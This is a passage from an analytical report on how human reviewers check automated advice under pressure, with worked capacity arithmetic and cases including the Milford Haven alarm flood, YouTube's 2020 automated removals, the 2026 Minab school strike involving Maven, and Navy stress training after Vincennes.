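Paulus and colleagues attribute the failure to merge the files largely to urgency. This is plausible because attempts to fix the data gave way to work on recommendations as the deadline approached. But every group was under time pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether a group with more time would have done better. People in the experiment knew the summary was flawed and still let it determine their decision. If software had produced the maps, the room might have had no analyst who knew about the missing months.

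### When authority moves to the expert

Research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few accidents, offers a different view of how authority changes in a crisis. According to this research, organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres follow a clear hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, regardless of rank. Researchers call this deference to expertise. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a junior sailor who sees debris on the deck can stop a landing.

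Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that the principles of these organizations can reduce rigidity, as can crew resource management, which trains aircrews to share information and question one another. This need not contradict Staw and colleagues. If a crew has practised handing decisions to the expert, doing so is its familiar response, and a threat might make it more likely. However, researchers chose these organizations for their good safety records, so studying them alone cannot show whether organizations with worse records behave differently.

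To defer to an expert, people also need to know who the expert is. In a second experiment, Kamphuis had 58 teams of Dutch officer cadets plan the same kind of evacuation. Some teams first had training in which they learned each member's role and had a guided discussion about how to combine what they knew. In the untrained teams, threat reduced members' awareness of who knew what, their coordination and their monitoring of one another's performance. It had none of these effects on the trained teams.

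Junior people may still hesitate to act on what they know. Driskell and Salas describe a flight simulation in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take control.

An organization that normally spreads decisions widely may be especially vulnerable if it suddenly centralizes them. *Asymmetry in structural adaptation* reports a command-and-control simulation in which 93 four-person teams found it harder to centralize their decision-making than to decentralize it. Kamphuis argues that suddenly centralizing leaves decisions to leaders who lack the necessary knowledge, and that this is worse than having been centralized from the start. Such leaders would have good reason to want an automated summary but would struggle to spot its mistakes.

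Automated advice also complicates deference to expertise, because people may treat the machine as the expert. A flood model may predict water levels better than anyone in the control centre, but if it has no data on a bridge that collapsed an hour ago, an engineer at the site knows more about the bridge.

### Threats that lead to change

Some organizations respond to threats by innovating. A company with money in reserve can afford to experiment, but one close to failure may not. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* cites digital photography and online bookselling as changes that force established companies to adapt. Gilbert (2005) studied newspapers facing digital media and found that a sense of threat made them more willing to invest in the new business but more rigid in their routines.

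Halinski (2023), in *Creativity during threat to organizational survival*, similarly argues that managers who fear for their organization's survival favour employees whose ideas adapt existing practice over employees whose ideas are radical. Threat may therefore encourage some kinds of change while discouraging others. For example, an organization in danger might quickly buy a new decision aid but keep a checking procedure designed for the old one.

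## When cases arrive faster than people can review them

A new decision aid can defeat an old checking procedure simply by producing more cases. Review capacity is the number of cases that the available people can properly check in a given time. Simple arithmetic shows whether there is enough of it:

time per case = reviewers × hours worked ÷ cases

Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can check 480 cases a day. If 4,800 cases arrive in a day, they can either check a tenth of them properly or spend one minute on each.

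The formula gives an optimistic estimate because it ignores breaks and assumes cases arrive evenly. If all 480 cases arrive first thing in the morning, some wait nearly eight hours even though the daily average looks manageable.

People may also adjust to a shortage of time in ways that nobody decided on. For example, the medical students in the prescribing experiment spent less time checking each drug when a case had more drugs.

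### Options when the queue overflows

Suppose the machine's advice is wrong in 1% of the 4,800 cases, or 48 of them, and ten-minute checks catch 80% of the wrong advice in the cases they cover. The organization has five main options, and these invented numbers illustrate how much they differ.

| Option | Wrong cases that get through | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue every case | 10 | The last case waits ten working days |
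| Check a random sample of 480 | 44 | 4,320 cases get no check |
| Check the 480 riskiest cases | 29, if half the wrong cases are among them | Everything depends on the risk score |
| Approve every case without checking | 48 | Nobody learns how often the machine is wrong |
| Stop the inflow after 480 cases | 1 | 4,320 cases get no decision |

A queue can last much longer than the surge that caused it. If 4,800 cases arrive in one day and reviewers can handle 480, then 4,320 are left waiting. Even if only 400 new cases arrive each day after that, reviewers can clear just 80 old ones a day and need 54 working days to catch up. That delay may be tolerable for insurance claims, but not for missile defense.

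Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, but it lets reviewers estimate how often the machine is wrong, even in cases that look safe. Reviewing the riskiest cases first catches more errors, but the risk score often comes from the same machine as the advice, so errors made with high confidence end up at the bottom of the list. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the review time on the riskiest cases and the rest on a random sample of the others.

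Reviewers could also spend one minute on every case. Checking the random sample catches 8% of the wrong advice (80% of the errors in a tenth of the cases), and catching more than that with a one-minute look at every case seems achievable. But hurried reviewers also reject good advice. If they wrongly rejected 2% of the 4,752 correct cases, they would add 95 errors, about twice as many as the machine made.

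### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted production at Texaco and Gulf's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the five-hour "barrage of alarms" that followed in the control room and ended in an explosion.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, gives figures for the accident and quotes HSE's 1997 investigation report. For several hours, alarms arrived at an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds. During that time, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a knock-out vessel, a tank that separates liquid from gas. The vessel overfilled, which led to the explosion. Repairs cost about £48 million.

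In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. Even if they had divided the alarms perfectly between them, they would have had 4.8 seconds for each:

2 operators × 660 seconds ÷ 275 alarms = 4.8 seconds

Within that time an operator had to detect the alarm, diagnose its cause, work out a response and carry it out. Acute stress may well have made this harder, but we can explain why the operators fell behind without it.

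Few of the five options were open to them. They could not queue the alarms, because the vessel kept filling while they worked. They could not sort by risk, because the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as "high" priority, including many that were only informative. If 80% of the final 275 had that label, ignoring all the others would have raised the time available for each alarm from 4.8 seconds to 6.

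The operators could have stopped the inflow by shutting the unit down. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short case summary, lists the attempts to keep the unit running among the failings. But the operators had to understand the state of the plant to see that the unit needed shutting down, and the summary also criticizes screens that gave no overview of the process. One control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. An operator would have had to compare the display with other readings to discover this, and a flood of alarms leaves little time for such checks.

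The flood was only one cause of the accident. HSE also found poor maintenance and a modification to the plant that nobody had properly assessed.

### Limits on alarms

HSE recommended that refineries distinguish safety-critical alarms from the rest and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. It added that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to an alarm. A 1998 study for HSE, based on visits to 15 chemical and power plants and a survey of 96 control room operators, concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread.

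In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. It recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. At the end, the operators at Milford Haven were getting 250 alarms every ten minutes, or 125 each. The guide is still in use, and PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) announced the guide's fourth edition.

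The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can effectively manage, and similarly gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

Plants can far exceed these limits even on ordinary days. Human Factors 101 quotes Andrew Hopkins's book about the Esso gas plant at Longford, the site of another major accident in 1998. Operators there dealt with at least 300 or 400 alarms a day, whereas one every ten minutes would add up to 144 a day. Investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift during one incident. The former inspector concedes that many hazardous sites would find the EEMUA limits hard to meet.

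The limits are based on the assumption that an operator's attention is fixed, and they restrict how much of it the machine may take up. Designers have to do most of this work in advance, by removing alarms that require no action and reserving the highest priority for those that matter most. Even then, operators will miss some alarms. If an operator has a 95% chance of getting each of the four steps right, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right is about 81%. For this reason, the former inspector held that preventing major accidents must not depend on a person answering an alarm.

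### YouTube with fewer reviewers

The number of reviewers at YouTube fell in 2020, whereas the problem at Milford Haven was a rise in cases. Normally, software flags videos that may break YouTube's rules and human reviewers then assess them. On 16 March, as the pandemic spread, YouTube announced that it was reducing staff in some offices and would let software remove some videos without human review. It warned that this would probably take down some videos that broke no rules, and that appeals would take longer.

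YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains why the company chose to remove more videos than its remaining reviewers had time to assess, knowing that some of the removals would be wrong. Removing only the videos they could assess would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

The table compares the last quarter before the change took full effect with the first full quarter after it. The removal counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the appeal counts from the news site MyJoyOnline, and the later reinstatement count from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The earlier reinstatement count follows from the success rate YouTube published.

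| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

TheWrap reports 5.6 million removals for the first quarter, which is consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. With either figure, the share of all removals that YouTube later reversed roughly doubled, from about 0.7% to 1.4%.

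The true share of wrong removals was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Fewer than half of the unappealed removals were probably wrong, though, since creators who broke the rules have less reason to appeal. YouTube also said that its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in a typical quarter. Not all of those would have been removed under the new arrangement, but the figure is a rough guide to how many mistakes human review had been preventing.

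Reviewers could have settled the question by reassessing a random sample of removals. If they had found 10% of a sample of 1,000 to be wrong, the true share would probably have been within two percentage points of that. At ten minutes per video, this would have taken ten reviewers about two days.

YouTube began to reverse the change within months. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules, according to the excerpt in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) reported that YouTube was bringing back more reviewers that September. In a later quarter listed in Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated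 72,301 videos, about 15% of the number appealed. The return of human review may explain much of the improvement, but the software and creators' habits could also have changed.

### Choosing which error to accept

The refinery's operators had to act on everything at once, at a speed set by the plant, and nobody could undo an explosion. YouTube's managers had time to choose which kind of mistake they would rather make for whole categories of video.

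Their choice can be written in the same form as the Patriot crew's decision to fire. Let p be the chance that a flagged video breaks the rules, H the harm of leaving such a video online, and C the harm of removing an innocent one. Removing a flagged video without review does less harm on average than leaving it up when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If leaving up a video that breaks the rules does as much harm as removing one that doesn't, the software should remove a video only when it is more likely than not to break the rules. If leaving it up does nine times as much harm, a 10% chance is enough. YouTube followed this logic when it accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it considered a missed video most harmful. Removals in these areas more than tripled. TheWrap reports that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000.

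YouTube also made wrong removals less harmful, which lowers C. It stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against creators, for videos that no human had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra staff to appeals so it could restore videos quickly.

Appeals are a way of sorting cases by risk. YouTube had to review about 325,000 appeals, or one for every 35 of its 11.4 million removals, and half of the appealed removals turned out to be mistakes. Creators chose which removals to appeal, and they had information about their videos that the software lacked. According to Google, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision handles each appeal, so the appeal is also a fairly independent check.

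However, appeals correct only mistakes that someone notices and has reason to contest. The creator of a harmful video that the software missed will not complain. Creators whose videos are wrongly removed have reason to appeal, but some will give up without doing so. Appeals also cannot undo all the harm. They cannot help someone killed by a wrong decision, and a video about that evening's news may be worthless by the time it is reinstated.

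### Why a human cannot approve every case

An organization might try to avoid these choices with a rule that a human must approve each case. Let N be the number of cases, t the time that a proper check takes, R the number of reviewers and h the hours that each one works. The rule guarantees proper checks only if

N × t ≤ R × h

If N rises tenfold while R and h stay the same, either cases wait or reviewers spend less than t on each. The rule allows the second outcome because it requires approval but sets no minimum for the review. The records will show a reviewer's name beside every case, whether the review took ten minutes or five seconds. The results may also look fine, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right as often as the machine.

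This problem can arise even when nobody feels stressed. Ten calm, well-rested experts who need ten minutes per case can properly check at most 480 cases in an eight-hour day, so training them to cope with pressure would not solve the problem. The same kind of limit applies to officers who approve targets, including the targets struck on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, and to people who answer approval prompts from AI agents.

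Better tools can raise the limit by making checks faster. If a clearer display cut the proper check from ten minutes to five, the ten reviewers could handle 960 cases, which is only a fifth of 4,800. Hiring can raise it too, but at ten minutes per check the organization would need 100 reviewers instead of ten, and there is rarely time to recruit and train them during a surge.

A workable rule would therefore set a minimum standard for the check, cap the number of cases per reviewer and specify what happens to the rest. If each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer could handle 48 cases in an eight-hour day. Any further cases might wait, the machine's decision might stand subject to appeal, or the whole process might stop. The right choice depends on how harmful a delay would be and whether anyone could reverse a mistake. If the organization hasn't chosen before the surge, reviewers will have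 to choose themselves, and the easiest way for them to clear the queue is to check each case less thoroughly.

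## The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One was a primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, and most of the dead were children. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers used the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir. Military commanders largely decide how many targets to attack in a day, whereas the refinery operators at Milford Haven could not control how fast their alarms arrived.

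### A school in the target database

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade before the strike, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images from 2016 that show the fence and a separate entrance. Later images also show blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt, according to a New York Times article in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

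US target records did not reflect these changes. The building was still coded as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, also reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

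By mid-March, officials had told Michigan Public (2026) and The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) that preliminary findings put the United States at fault. Reuters (2026) reported that the formal inquiry was administrative and could lead to disciplinary action. The officer in charge of it submitted a report in April, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by early December, so most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from unnamed officials.

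### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, spent months matching names from many sources, and its count is the best documented. Other counts differ from it by up to 25.

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars, October | At least 157, all named | 123 |
| Minab's prosecutor in April, cited by Airwars | 156 | 120 students |
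| Iranian state media, cited by Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| The Intercept, March | At least 175 | "Most" |
| Bloomberg Government, May | About 180 | Not given |

The prosecutor lowered Iran's official toll from 168 to 156 after further investigation, and the new figure includes a fetus. The figure of 168 children probably comes from mistaking the earlier total for everyone killed for the number of children. Counting was difficult because the explosions left many bodies unrecognizable and Iran had shut down the internet.

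### What Maven did

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to identify targets faster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the current system combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that staff can plan a strike within this one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest and rank targets, and it uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarize documents.

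Nobody has established whether Maven suggested the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the school as part of an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision, but also quotes officials who thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably on a list that the US military built over decades. If Maven drew its suggestions from that list, it may have only repeated an old human mistake.

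*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an earlier strike on a new target found by Maven. During a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A survivor said all three in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

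### The time available per target

The formula for review capacity gives a rough idea of the constraint at Minab. Suppose 20 reviewers were on duty at every moment of the first 24 hours, which would take 60 people in three shifts:

20 reviewers × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 28.8 minutes per target

Albergotti's sources say that people would normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Twenty reviewers with 48 hours would have had about 58 minutes per target, and five reviewers with 24 hours would have had about 7 minutes. These figures only illustrate how staffing and time could limit review, because the real number of reviewers is unknown and many targets were probably ready long before the war.

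Some useful checks would have taken much less than 29 minutes. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. If looking up a site on the web takes five minutes, 20 people could look up 1,000 sites in just over four hours. So the pace alone did not rule out this check, although someone had to think of it and assign people to do it.

| Possible check | Would it have exposed the error? | Did anyone make it just before the strike? |
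| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the target with the official database | No | Probably |
| Consult the list of protected sites | Probably not, since the list was out of date | Unknown |
| Study a recent satellite image | Very likely | Unknown |
| Search the web | Very likely | Apparently not |
| Ask a specialist in civilian harm | Possibly | No, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Vet the underlying intelligence again | Probably | Unclear |

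Reviewers might not have needed a recent image to doubt the label. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, and Bloomberg found playground markings in an image from 2018. If both reports are right, the old imagery already contained evidence that a reviewer could have found by studying the building. Albergotti's sources, however, say the changes were subtle and that reviewers had little reason to doubt the label without comparing old and new images.

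### Competing accounts of the cause

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more information than human analysts can. That claim is speculative, because software can find a school in a business listing only if someone has connected it to business listings.

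Bloomberg published a different account in September, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, the officials named over-reliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. That headline and the title of a French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, overstate the finding, since both articles list AI among several causes. In Bloomberg's account, Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

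Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Even if this is true, staff may have over-relied on the software. If they expected Maven to perform a check that it did not, it could have worked as designed while nobody checked the intelligence.

Both groups of sources accept that the target data were wrong, but they disagree about whether faster software made people less likely to notice the error. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg are better placed to know because they took part in the inquiry, whereas many of Albergotti's sources were describing how the US normally selects targets.

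CNN's account in July complicates the charge of over-reliance on automated advice. Its sources said senior commanders had bypassed warnings, in critical databases, that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to The New Arab, the warnings were built into the software that staff use to develop targets.

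The software may have warned about the age of the data in general but missed the contradiction between Minab's entry and the analyst's note. In that case, people made two opposite mistakes. Staff who assumed the file was sound because Maven hadn't flagged it made an omission error. Commanders who bypassed a correct warning relied too little on automated advice, as the crew of Flight 447 did with the stall warning. Teaching everyone to distrust the software might have prevented the first mistake but made the second more likely.

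### How much pressure explains

The wrong entry had been in the database for years before the war. People reviewed the building several times when no campaign was under way and did not correct the entry, so wartime pressure cannot explain how the error got there or why it stayed.

More time in February would not necessarily have helped either. Suppose that N targets include a share e with outdated entries, and that a check has a chance s of revealing an outdated entry. The number of outdated targets that get through is

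N × e × (1 − s)

If the database entries for 1% of 1,000 targets are outdated, ten targets are wrong. A reviewer who checks them against the same database will catch none of the errors, whether the check takes 30 seconds or 29 minutes. If checking against recent imagery catches 80% of the errors, only two get through. The identification query before the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado had a similar weakness, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply as evidence.

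Pressure is a better explanation for the last failure, when commanders allegedly went ahead despite the warnings. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target. A faster process can remove the time when vetting would otherwise happen, since nobody has to wait for the rest of the planning to catch up.

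The commanders also had more freedom to wait than a Patriot crew, because a building does not move and postponing one strike by a day is far less dangerous than failing to stop a missile in flight. They may have wanted to hit a naval base near the strait before its forces could respond, but they could have done that without hitting every building in the compound at once.

Staff cuts could cause the same lack of checking even without time pressure. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Working 24 hours straight, one person could spend 86 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, while ten people could have spent more than 14 minutes on each. Wes Bryant, a former official in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating the lists of protected sites. But he also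 said the lists were known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts probably worsened an existing problem.

There is no public evidence about how stressed the reviewers were or what they paid attention to, so attentional narrowing remains a guess. In the virtual-height experiment, people who checked more were protecting themselves from a fall. The reviewers, by contrast, were probably not in physical danger from a wrong label, and the people at risk in Minab had no part in the review.

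### Lavender and the 20-second review

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza describe much shorter checks. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They said they did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

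The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the content of the check was as much of a problem as its length. Confirming that someone is a man reveals very little about whether he is a militant. Of the people the system wrongly marked, the check would remove only the women and girls. Checking against an outdated database is similarly useless for catching outdated entries, even if a reviewer spends half an hour on it. No comparable report gives the time anyone spent reviewing the school in Minab.

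### Using AI to check the targets

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

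This could make good use of scarce reviewers. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are outdated, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of the 990 sound ones. People would then have about 59 cases to examine. At 29 minutes each, 20 reviewers could finish in less than an hour and a half. But the software would have to use sources that are not already in the target database. If it reread only the existing entries, it could find them consistent and still miss the school.

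The tenth outdated target would go through without a flag, and reviewers would have less reason to check it than before. The medical students in the prescribing experiment missed many more dangerous drugs when the software gave no alert than when they knew it was off. If some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch stale data before it had this function, they will probably expect it even more now.

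Better flags would also not stop a commander willing to bypass them. A tighter procedure could block a strike until a named person had resolved the warning, and require vetting when an entry is older than a set limit. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Cohen reports that in July only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the Minab strike had told investigators, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from it.

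## Training to keep checking under pressure: the US Navy after Vincennes

In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a hostile aircraft and reported as descending, although it was climbing. The US Navy then tried to pass on the lessons to people who still had to make such decisions. It set up Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that ran for about nine years and tried to improve both the displays officers used and the training they received.

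### Showing the evidence on both sides

McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, who describe a training system based on the programme's findings, also trace TADMUS to a second incident. In 1987 the US frigate Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Teaching crews to hold fire longer might have saved the airliner, but it would have made another disaster like the Stark more likely. Crews needed to get better at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones (a higher d′), not just change how willing they were to shoot.

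The researchers tested officers in simulated air warfare, varying how busy the airspace was and how ambiguous the aircraft were. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that existing systems served even experienced officers poorly in intense peacekeeping scenarios near a coast. In *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe the programme as an attempt to design a better system using recent decision theory. Their prototype supported two ways experts reason. Sometimes an expert recognizes a familiar type of situation and knows what to do. In an ambiguous case, the expert looks for an explanation that fits all the evidence. The prototype therefore showed the evidence for and against an identification and let officers compare several explanations.

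A standard formula for weighing evidence shows why the second half of the list matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for each clue

A clue's ratio is how many times more likely the clue is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is harmless. Suppose that one aircraft in ten is hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 9. This one is heading for the ship and has not answered the radio, two clues with a ratio of 3 each. Multiplying the odds by both ratios raises them to 1 to 1, a 50% chance. But the aircraft is also climbing (a ratio of 0.2) and flying along a civilian air route (0.5), which lowers the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9%. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes the clues are independent. Still, an officer whose attention has narrowed to the two alarming clues will greatly overestimate the danger, and a display that keeps the other two in view could prevent this.

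Such a display is itself a decision aid, so an officer may treat its list as complete and stop looking for anything else. The display also needs good data. A clearer display might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, whose system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but it probably would not have helped the Patriot crews, who had little independent evidence.

The programme's training covered teamwork and critical thinking. Entin and Serfaty taught naval teams to notice mounting stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. These teams did better in simulated combat than untrained ones. Other officers learned to turn their assessment of an aircraft into a story, look for facts that did not fit, and ask what they would have to assume to explain those facts away. If the assumptions were implausible, they looked for another story. They also learned to judge first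 whether they had time to do this.

By the programme's own account, its first seven years showed that training and decision support each improved the performance of combat teams, and it spent its last two years testing the two together. These results are only indirect evidence about cross-checking, because a team can perform better by tracking more aircraft or reacting sooner, without checking identifications more carefully.

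According to McCarthy and colleagues, the Navy later moved towards training on board ship because of smaller budgets, smaller crews and more overseas operations. Their training system was interactive and self-paced, which is practical at sea, but people who set their own pace may get little practice working under time pressure.

### Stress inoculation

Two of the Navy's training researchers also helped to evaluate stress inoculation, which teaches people coping skills and then has them practise under rising stress. Clinicians developed it in the early 1970s to treat phobias. It has three phases, which might look like this for a radar operator:

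1. **Education.** The operator learns how stress affects people, including how a threatening label can hold their attention.
2. **Skill practice.** The operator practises slow breathing and a fixed order for checking altitude, speed and radio contact.
3. **Application.** The operator uses these skills in simulated attacks with more and more aircraft and less and less time.

Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Because some studies measured several outcomes, they supplied 70 separate tests. The pooled results are correlations (r) between having the training and doing better. If the trained and untrained groups are equally large, a correlation converts into a difference in standard deviations:

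difference = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²)

| Outcome | Tests | Correlation | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less anxiety about the particular task | 19 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| Less anxiety in general at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Better performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

If performance follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen trained person would outperform a randomly chosen untrained one about 67% of the time. This gain is useful but only about half as large as the effect on anxiety about the task.

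Reducing anxiety and improving performance also seem to need different kinds of practice. When people rehearsed their coping skills by imagining the stressful situation, the correlation was 0.61 for anxiety about the task and 0.16 for performance. When they acted the skills out, it was 0.27 for anxiety and 0.48 for performance. More sessions reduced anxiety further but did not improve performance. Someone who chose a course by how confident its graduates felt could easily pick one that did less for their performance.

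The evidence on performance is limited. Only one of the 11 tests took place outside a laboratory, and only two had a comparison group that spent as much time on some other activity. Training helped performance less in larger groups. The fitted line implies a correlation of about 0.43 for groups of five and 0.14 for groups of 12, though a line through 11 points is only a rough guide. Most importantly, Saunders and colleagues could not test whether practising under gradually rising stress helped, because too few studies included this step, the one that most resembles preparation for combat.

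Some evidence suggests that the skills carry over to new situations. In a later laboratory experiment, Driskell, Johnston and Salas found that the benefits of stress training persisted when people faced a new stressor or a new task. *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, a more recent analysis, pooled experiments on practising under pressure in fields such as sport and law enforcement. It found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations, close to the earlier figure, and both novices and experienced people benefited. It also called for tests of how long the improvement lasts and whether it appears in real competitions and operations.

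None of this shows that people who cope better will check automated advice more. People who are less anxious might have more attention for the evidence. But in the virtual-height experiment, people checked most where they felt most at risk, so training that removed their fear could also have made them less cautious. The second phase of stress inoculation can include any skill, and trainers who want people to verify advice probably have to teach and measure verification directly.

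### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, researchers in Berlin, tried this on the simulated life-support system that the sleep-deprived students supervised. They let some trainees see the aid give wrong diagnoses, and told the others only that it could. Those who had seen the failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), about a fifth of all participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, so more checking did not guarantee that people would catch the error.

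In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 engineering students on an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All were warned that it could fail. For about half, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. In the main test, the aid gave nine correct alarms before it first failed to report a fault. Of the students who had experienced unreported faults in training, 18% missed this one, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

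Later the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students followed. The proportion was about the same in both groups. Students who had learned not to rely on the aid to raise an alarm still trusted its diagnoses. A training course would therefore need to include every important kind of failure, but its designers may not know all of them.

People also learn from failures during real work. When the aid missed a second fault in the main test, the two groups did about equally well, because the students who had only been warned had by then seen the aid fail. A simulator lets people see such failures without harming anyone.

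In a larger experiment, Manzey and colleagues studied how successes and failures affect checking over time. They gave 88 engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults and made the repair once the student approved. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. Every student then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

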